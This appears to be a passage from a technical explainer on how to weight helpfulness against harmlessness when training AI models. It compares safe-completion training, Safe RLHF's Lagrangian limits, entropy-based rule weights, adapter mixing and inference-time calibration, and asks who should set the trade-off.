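OpenAI compared safe-completion training with its older refusal training, in which the model learns to comply or refuse. It trained two versions of a model like o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, whose purpose could be innocent or malicious, and about equally safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful than the other version's, by a small margin for benign and dual-use prompts but by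 more than 1 point on a 4-point scale for malicious ones.

Part of that last gain comes from the scoring scale. A hard refusal gets 1 point and a refusal with useful alternatives gets up to 3, so a model that has learned only to refuse can't score well on malicious prompts.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy or the models' names provide a better check. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five reviewers compared each pair of answers.

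| Comparison | Safe answers | More helpful answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled: safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| Released: o3 | 85% | 32% |
| Released: GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. In the controlled experiment, the share of answers reviewers rated clearly unsafe also fell by a third. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking is less informative because those models differ in many other ways.

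In a controlled comparison on 620 prompts related to biological risk, the safe-completion model was as safe as the refusal-trained one and about half a point more helpful. For the released models, OpenAI's grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to these prompts as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These results are good evidence for the whole method, but they don't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores. Before reinforcement learning, the safe-completion model also trained on different example answers, which taught it to choose between a full answer, a limited answer and a refusal with alternatives. OpenAI did not train a version that added h and s, so the broader definition of helpfulness may have mattered more than the formula.

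A weighted geometric mean multiplies the scores, as h^w · s^(1 − w). *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which describes a system for ranking lists of items, uses one because a low score on any goal pulls the whole reward down. It first rescales each goal's scores using the minimum and maximum in the group, with a small floor so that one low score can't reduce the reward to zero. The weights still need tuning, and *OneTrans-GSR* notes that the method does not guarantee a Pareto-optimal result. If the group contained only the balanced and lopsided responses, rescaling would give each of them the top score on one goal and the floor on the other, so they would tie again with equal weights.

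### The same two responses under each rule

The table applies each rule to the balanced and lopsided responses. For switching, it uses the probabilities as the two models' scores and gives the reward in log-odds, as Meta did before whitening.

| Rule | Balanced | Lopsided | Higher reward | What the developer must choose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sum | 4.39 | 4.39 | Tie | Weight |
| Llama 2 switch, risky prompt | 2.20 | −0.20 | Balanced | Which prompts count as risky |
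| Llama 2 switch, other prompt | 2.20 | 4.60 | Lopsided | Safety threshold |
| Log-sigmoid sum | −0.21 | −0.81 | Balanced | Reference for each goal |
| Sum of sigmoids | 1.80 | 1.44 | Balanced | Reference for each goal |
| Inada, harmlessness only | 3.36 | 4.19 | Lopsided | Threshold, penalty and curve |
| Inada, both scores | 2.32 | 1.32 | Balanced | The same for each goal |
| Product | 0.81 | 0.45 | Balanced | What 0 and 1 mean on each scale |

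The rules can be compared only by how they order the responses, because the size of a gap depends on the KL coefficient λ. The product raises the balanced response's odds by a factor of only 1.4 with λ = 1, but by a factor of 6.2 with λ = 0.2.

The rules that prefer the balanced response limit how much extra helpfulness can raise the combined score, or ignore helpfulness altogether. The Llama 2 switch accepts the lopsided response on an ordinary prompt because its harmlessness score of 0.45 is well above the threshold of 0.15. That may be reasonable if the reference is an excellent answer, since a response can lose to it slightly more than half the time and still be harmless.

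A threshold or reference is easier to choose than a weight, because people can say whether they would prefer a response to a particular refusal, but few could say how many points of helpfulness are worth a point of harmlessness. But what counts as a good response depends on which reference the developer picks. For harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that". When they combined the goals, they used the starting policy's median response. If the starting policy answers most requests for instructions to make a poison, its median response to such a request is harmful, and slightly less harmful instructions would count as good.

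## How can the weights be chosen?

Every rule for combining the scores requires the developer to set a number, such as a weight, a threshold or a reference level. For a weighted sum, developers usually run a sweep, training one assistant at each of several weights, evaluating them all and keeping the one that best balances helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Sweeping the weights

A sweep over the weights makes the choice easier because people can read the answers of two trained assistants and say which one they would release, even if they can't say how much helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth.

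But each weight tried needs its own training run. In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) reported that trying five weights on an open model with 9 billion parameters took five runs and 160,000 sampled responses. The results cover only those five weights. If the developer later retrains either reward model, the scale of its scores can change, and the developer then has to repeat the sweep. The number of settings also grows quickly with the number of goals. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 settings for two goals and 92,378 for ten.

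The best weight depends on which model scores the answers. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty on harm in best-of-k sampling. They scored the answers with the reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project, and also with GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model that rated them from 1 to 10. The Safe RLHF scores changed a great deal with the penalty, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings were nearly the same with no penalty as with one far above what the safety limit required. GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Safe RLHF models.

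Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini merges helpfulness and harmlessness into a general impression of quality, and recommend the specialised models for measuring the trade-off. Their conclusion is plausible, but the specialised models come from the Peking University group that also built the training data, so they probably share some tendencies with the models that selected the answers. A developer who evaluated the sweep with GPT-4o-mini alone would conclude that the weight hardly matters.

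The test prompts and the KL penalty also affect the choice. Nearly every answer to an ordinary request is safe, so a sweep on ordinary requests will favour a high weight on helpfulness, while a sweep on red-team prompts will favour a low one. In the email example, the assistant trained with equal weights gives out the stranger's address 22% of the time if λ = 0.5 and 10% of the time if λ = 0.25. A developer who will accept up to 10% would keep equal weights at λ = 0.25 but would need a lower weight on helpfulness at λ = 0.5. In Wang and colleagues' sweep to test their log-sigmoid sum, the best weight also differed between best-of-k and reinforcement learning.

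Rules of thumb, such as the untested advice in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* to double the weight on safety, avoid the expense.

### A limit instead of a weight

With Safe RLHF, the Peking University method from 2023, the developer sets a limit on harm and the training process finds the weight. Dai and colleagues replaced the harmlessness reward with a cost model, c, which gives high scores to harmful responses. Its training loss combines the usual Bradley–Terry term with a term for each response's safe or unsafe label:

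−log σ( s · c(x, y) )

where s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The label term makes σ(c) the predicted chance that annotators would call the response harmful. A cost of 0 means 50%, and a cost of −2 means 12%. In the first of three rounds of training, the cost model put 95.6% of test responses on the right side of zero. The models in the two later rounds managed about 85%.

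Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average instead:

maximise E[ r_help(x, y) ] subject to E[ c(x, y) ] + d ≤ 0

The number d is a safety margin. With d = 0.5, for example, the average cost must be −0.5 or lower. To train under this limit, they turned it into a penalty with an adjustable price, μ, known as a Lagrange multiplier:

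min over policies, max over μ ≥ 0, of −E[ r_help ] + μ · ( E[ c ] + d )

In its simplest form, training repeats three steps:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and both models score every answer.
2. The training program averages the costs, adds d and adjusts the price: μ ← max( 0, μ + η · (average cost + d) ), where η is a step size.
3. PPO updates the policy using r_help − μ · c as the reward.

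Suppose μ starts at 1, η is 0.5 and d is 0. If the average cost in the first batch is 0.8, μ rises to 1.4. If the second batch averages 0.3, μ rises to 1.55. If the third batch averages −0.2, the policy is within the limit and μ falls to 1.45.

Dai and colleagues compared this method with fixed values of μ, which they call reward shaping. They tried 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model, Alpaca-7B. The extreme values improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but still did worse than the adjustable weight.

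It is surprising that the adjustable weight beat every fixed weight tested, because if μ settles at some value, a run with μ fixed there from the start has the same ideal policy. The best fixed value may lie between the values tested, since the grid has nothing between 0.5 and 1 or between 2 and 5. Changing the weight during training may also make training easier, or the difference may be due to chance. The experiment shows that one run with an adjustable weight can spare a developer a sweep over fixed weights, but it doesn't rule out that a fixed weight could do as well.

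Over all three rounds, the share of answers that human reviewers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges rated the final model much more helpful than Alpaca-7B. Each round added new preference data, and the last two added new red-team prompts, so the adjustable weight can account for only part of this improvement.

### The weight inside the limit

Setting a limit doesn't get rid of the weighted sum. With r_harm = −c, the reward in step 3 is r_help + μ · r_harm, which is (1 + μ) times a weighted average with a helpfulness weight of

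w = 1 / (1 + μ)

Setting μ = 1 therefore gives equal weights, and μ = 2 gives a weight of one third. Because of the factor (1 + μ), raising μ also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that, for the ideal policy, the average cost never rises as μ increases. It falls at a rate equal to the variance of the costs among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by the KL coefficient. If the ideal policy for helpfulness alone would break the limit, the best μ is the one at which the average cost equals the limit. Otherwise, the best μ is zero. Economists call this value a shadow price, the rate at which helpfulness falls as the limit becomes stricter.

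The table applies this to the request for a stranger's email address, with the same invented scores as before, λ = 0.5 and a limit of zero.

| Price μ | Equivalent weight on helpfulness | Gives the address | Declines | Offers another route | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 88% | 0.2% | 12% | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 47% | 1% | 52% | 0.38 |
| **0.68** | **0.59** | **29%** | **2%** | **69%** | **0.00** |
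| 1 | 0.50 | 10% | 4% | 87% | −0.41 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.2% | 8% | 92% | −0.63 |

The method arrives at a weight of 0.68. With this weight, the assistant meets the limit but still gives out the address 29% of the time, because the safe answers have harm scores below zero, which offset the scores of the harmful ones. The compensation problem therefore occurs between responses as well as between goals.

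The same thing happens across prompts. If 90% of the training prompts are ordinary requests whose answers average −2, the answers to the other 10% could average as much as +18 before the policy broke a limit of zero. Below that point, the multiplier would fall to zero and training would reward helpfulness alone. The effect of a limit therefore depends on the mix of prompts. Dai and colleagues adjusted their mix before each round and started with prompts drawn mainly from safety datasets, so a developer can't infer from their results what the same limit would do on everyday traffic.

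### Limits on more than the average

Several later methods change the limit or the way a model learns to meet it. Chittepu and colleagues, whose lead author also led the first two, describe them briefly:

- HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability.
- RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, because a limit on the average can miss failures that are rare but severe.
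- SafeDPO (2025) keeps the idea of a safety constraint but trains the model directly on labelled examples, which avoids reinforcement learning.

A constraint on the distribution of costs can distinguish between policies that have the same average cost. Suppose one policy's responses always have a cost of −0.5, while another's have a cost of −1 in 95% of cases and +9 in the other 5%. Both average −0.5, so Safe RLHF treats them as equally safe. A rule that compares how often each policy exceeds a given cost would distinguish between them, since the first never exceeds zero and the second does in 5% of responses.

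Agnihotri's dissertation, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), extends the approach to several goals. Its MOPO algorithm maximises one goal and keeps the others above adjustable thresholds. The developer must decide which goal to maximise, and the choice matters because training stops rewarding the others once they meet their thresholds.

### Keeping the price steady

Training can become unstable because the policy and the weight on harmlessness affect each other. A high weight makes the policy more cautious, so the average harm score drops below the limit and the weight falls. The policy then becomes less cautious, the harm score rises above the limit, and the weight goes up again.

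*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows with a simple example that this cycle can grow instead of dying out. Two numbers x and y follow the updates x ← x + αy and y ← y − αx, and the solution is zero for both. Each step multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²), so with α = 0.1 the pair is about 1.6 times as far away after 100 steps. Averaging the positions over many steps can still give a good answer, and the older guarantees apply to that average, but a developer releases the last version of the model.

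Their remedy is to base each price change on a forecast. If the current excess over the limit is g_t and the previous one was g_(t−1), the update uses

2g_t − g_(t−1)

In the earlier example, when the average cost fell from 0.8 to 0.3, the ordinary rule raised the multiplier from 1.4 to 1.55. The policy is already moving quickly towards the limit, so the forecast cost is 2 × 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the multiplier falls to 1.3 instead.

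Li, Ju and Shroff prove that if this method forecasts the policy as well as the weights, the latest policy gets steadily closer to the best one. The proof assumes that scores are bounded, that the starting policy gives every possible response some probability, and that at least one policy meets the limits by some margin. For a real neural network, they prove only that the policy ends up near the best one, at a distance that depends on sampling noise and on what the network can represent.

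They also trained Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF's published reward and cost models. The forecasting method met the safety limit, while the ordinary one ended with worse safety and a lower reward. They chose large step sizes to make the ordinary method unstable, so the test shows that forecasting can work with poorly chosen step sizes, but not that it improves on a well-tuned ordinary run.

### Taking the weights from data

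A developer can also calculate weights from the scores. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, did this for ten safety rules, such as preventing discrimination and protecting privacy. They used Llama3-70B to rate about 140,000 responses on each rule, then checked how often each rule gave the higher rating to the response people preferred. Rules with widely scattered ratings were less accurate. The correlation between accuracy and rating entropy was −0.84 on HH-RLHF and −0.96 on the Peking University data.

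Entropy measures how evenly the ratings are spread over the possible values:

H = −Σ p · log p

where p is the share of responses that receive each rating. ENCORE gives rule k the weight

w_k = exp( −H_k / τ ) / Σ_j exp( −H_j / τ )

with τ set to 2. Suppose one rule spreads its ratings evenly over five values, so that H = 1.61, and another gives the same rating to 90% of responses and spreads the rest over the other four, so that H = 0.46. The second rule gets 1.8 times the weight of the first. A small τ makes the differences sharper, and a very large one makes the weights equal.

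Li and colleagues tested the weights on the safety part of RewardBench, a public test of reward models. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each version ranked correctly. All versions used the same 8-billion-parameter network.

| How the ten rules are weighted | All safety tasks | Questions to decline | Safe prompts that sound dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 85.5% | 79.4% | 70.4% |
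| Random weights | 84.2% | 81.6% | 65.3% |
| Weights from a trained network | 86.0% | 77.2% | 73.6% |
| ENCORE | 88.5% | 91.9% | 72.4% |

Most of ENCORE's gain over equal weights comes from one set of questions, those that an assistant should decline. With a different starting network, ENCORE scored 83.1%, random weights 80.6% and equal weights 77.7%. Because random weights beat equal weights by almost 3 points there, a gain of 3 points in the first experiment may be partly due to chance. Li and colleagues didn't train an assistant on the combined score.

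The explanation for the result is also doubtful. ENCORE argues that evenly spread ratings resemble random guessing, but a rule could use all five ratings equally often and still rate the better response higher every time. Its theorem that training would give high-entropy rules almost no weight defines such a rule as one that doesn't rate correct responses above incorrect ones, so it assumes the link between high entropy and inaccuracy that it is meant to explain. As an earlier section showed, scattered ratings also give a rule more influence on a sum, and ENCORE may work partly by undoing that.

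The method is practical because it needs no training beyond the multi-rule reward model and takes its weights from the training ratings. Li and colleagues warn that searching for weights on a benchmark risks leaking the test answers into the model.

Accuracy is a reasonable basis for weighting several imperfect measures of one thing. ENCORE's ten rules are all meant to measure safety, so it resembles a same-target ensemble in which the more reliable members get more weight. This reasoning doesn't apply to helpfulness and harmlessness, which are different goals. Annotators in the Safe RLHF project agreed with each other slightly more often on helpfulness than on safety, but that doesn't show that helpfulness matters more. Even among safety rules, a rule against a rare and deadly kind of harm may get too little weight because it does little to predict annotators' everyday choices.

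### Choosing the weight after training

If no single weight suits every use, a developer can choose the weight after training. In rewarded soups, an early method for this from 2023, the developer trains one model per goal from the same starting point, then averages the models' parameters in any proportion. Two training runs give a range of assistants, but neither run prepares its model for averaging.

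LambdaMix, the method that Karouzos and Aletras propose, trains the mixture itself. It starts from a frozen model and adds a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, for each goal. Training repeats the following cycle:

1. Pick a weight w for helpfulness and 1 − w for harmlessness.
2. Mix the two adapters in those proportions and generate a group of responses.
3. Score every response on both goals, standardise each score within the group, and combine them with the same w.
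4. Update both adapters with GRPO.

The weights start at 0.5 each and vary more widely as training continues. After training, the developer or the user can choose any weight w, and the model answers according to that mixture without further training or a reward model.

Karouzos and Aletras compared methods by hypervolume, the area of the helpfulness–harmlessness chart that a method's results cover, measured from a shared reference point. A larger area means a better set of options. On the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, LambdaMix reached 0.8735, while the best alternative, which states the desired weights in the prompt, reached 0.7760. LambdaMix reached 0.8481 without standardising each score separately. Standardising improved helpfulness and harmlessness results on all four models, but it helped only two of the four on a mathematics task and neither of the two on a rewriting task.

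The adapters have to be trained with the weights that will be used later. When Karouzos and Aletras varied the mixture but kept the reward weights at 0.5, the average harmlessness score changed by only 0.11 across all settings of w. When they varied only the reward weights, it changed by 0.17, and when they varied both together, by 1.98. LambdaMix also needed one run and 32,000 sampled responses, a fifth of what the five-weight sweep took. At equal weights, it scored higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness than any of the ten models trained at fixed weights with GRPO or GDPO.

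All the helpfulness and harmlessness scores behind these gains came from the Safe RLHF project's reward and cost models. On one other model, Olmo 3, a method that switches between separately trained adapters covered more area. The weight also controls the average score better than the score of a single answer. On a question about manipulation in marketing, the harmlessness score was 10.6 with all the weight on harmlessness, 5.8 at equal weights and 7.8 with all the weight on helpfulness, so a user who moved from equal weights to full weight on helpfulness would have received a safer answer.

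LARA, from Chittepu and colleagues, sets the weight on harm when the model is used, without changing the model's parameters. The developer collects several answers from the model to each of a small set of prompts, scores them with a helpfulness model and a cost model, and estimates the average cost at any weight μ. The average cost never rises as μ increases, so a binary search can find the right weight. In the email example, μ = 1 gives an average cost of −0.41, which is stricter than necessary, and μ = 0.5 gives 0.38, which is too lax. The search then tries 0.75 and 0.625 and converges on 0.68. The model then answers by best-of-k, choosing the response with the highest r_help − μ · c.

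For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the search gave a multiplier of 0.6 on harmlessness, which is a weight of about 0.63 on helpfulness. In the tests, lower multipliers broke the safety limit and higher ones reduced helpfulness for little extra safety. LARA gave the best trade-off among the methods that don't retrain the model, though Safe RLHF, which does retrain it, did better. The proof applies to the ideal policy, which best-of-k only approximates, and the result depends on the sample prompts resembling real ones. Chittepu and colleagues suggest repeating the search on random resamples of the prompts and using one of the higher multipliers as a precaution, but they haven't analysed how well this works.

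Training a model on an average of the rewards can make best-of-k less effective, because best-of-k can only choose among the responses the model produces. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* gives an example in which a response is a number y between 0 and 1. One goal has reward 1 − y², which is highest at 0, and the other has reward 1 − (1 − y)², which is highest at 1. A policy trained on the equal average always answers 0.5 and scores 0.75 on either goal. If users will pick the better of two samples, the best policy instead spreads its answers evenly between 0 and 1. For either goal, the better of two such answers scores 0.83 on average.

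Gans gives a more general argument for choosing late. Suppose a developer doesn't know whether the right weight on helpfulness will turn out to be 0.7 or 0.3, and thinks each equally likely. For the question about mixing two medicines, with the earlier scores, the value of each response is:

| Response | Value if w = 0.7 | Value if w = 0.3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full answer | **0.95** | −0.45 | 0.25 |
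| Careful partial answer | 0.70 | 0.30 | **0.50** |
| Refusal | −0.80 | **0.80** | 0.00 |

A developer who must commit now would choose the partial answer, which has an average value of 0.50. One who can wait would choose the full answer in the first case and the refusal in the second, for an average value of 0.875. Choosing later is never worse if it takes no extra resources and the choice is correct, because the partial answer is still available.

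Gans proves the main version of this for models that predict yes-or-no outcomes. Under his conditions, building one user's priorities into training makes the predictions less informative, and no later adjustment can restore what the model didn't learn. He recommends training a safety classifier to give accurate probabilities and applying the unequal costs of mistakes afterwards, for example by setting the threshold at which the assistant refuses. His conclusion that RLHF with one fixed weighting loses flexibility rests on a separate argument. However, training on one weighting saves money on every reply, since the assistant doesn't have to generate several answers and pick one.

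### Who should set the weight?

When the weight was a training setting, the developer chose it, and the annotators influenced its effect because their preferences set the scale of the scores. Methods that accept a weight after training let an operator (a business that builds a product on the model), the user, or the public (through some collective process) choose it.

The case for letting operators choose the weights is that safety requirements vary between applications and groups of users. Chittepu and colleagues make this point, and name medical, legal and educational assistants as areas where harmful answers are especially worrying. A clinic could set its own limit on harm and calibrate it on its own patients' questions, without retraining. But the limit applies to the average harm over those questions. An operator whose users mostly ask harmless questions would end up with a low weight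 on harm, and the few dangerous requests would then get little protection.

Users know best what they want from an answer, and a provider may not know their preferences even when they are using the model. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* avoids this problem by letting users pick the best of several responses themselves. But letting users set the weights could also let them turn off the protection against harm. Karouzos and Aletras warn that their method lets people lower the weight on harmlessness, and recommend that developers test the available settings for harmful outputs and restrict them where needed. The person at risk may also be someone other than the user. For example, a user who asks for a stranger's email address has little reason to give weight to the stranger's privacy.

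Gans raises a different difficulty, which is that people often make poor use of a choice. He cites a study of radiologists who received accurate probabilities from an AI system and often overrode confident predictions with worse judgments of their own. In his model, attention has a price, and building the preference into training is better when

price of attention > value lost by building it in / amount of information the user no longer has to process

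If building in a default loses 2 units of value but spares the user 4 units of information, the default is better when a unit of attention is worth more than 0.5 units of value. Busy or inexperienced users are therefore better served by a sensible default. Gans adds that a simple interface, such as a short list of recommendations, can spare users much of the same effort while keeping the flexible model underneath. For an assistant, that could mean a few presets that the developer has tested.

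The public has the strongest claim to set the weight when the harm falls on people outside the conversation, but the sources offer no tested way for it to do so. The 2024 project *Collective Constitutional AI* took its rules for a model from public input. *ENCORE*, by Li and colleagues, reports that the project then applied randomly selected subsets of those rules. If so, a rule's influence would depend on the random selection rather than on how much the public cared about it.

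Constrained training is one possible way to divide the decision between users and those responsible for safety. In Li, Ju and Shroff's formulation, some goals have weights that express the user's trade-off, and others have minimum levels that every policy must meet. A user could then weigh brevity against detail, while the developer or a regulator fixes the limit on harm. Gans notes that safety policies and regulations get revised, which is a reason to keep this limit outside the trained parameters, so that whoever is responsible for it can change it without a new training run.
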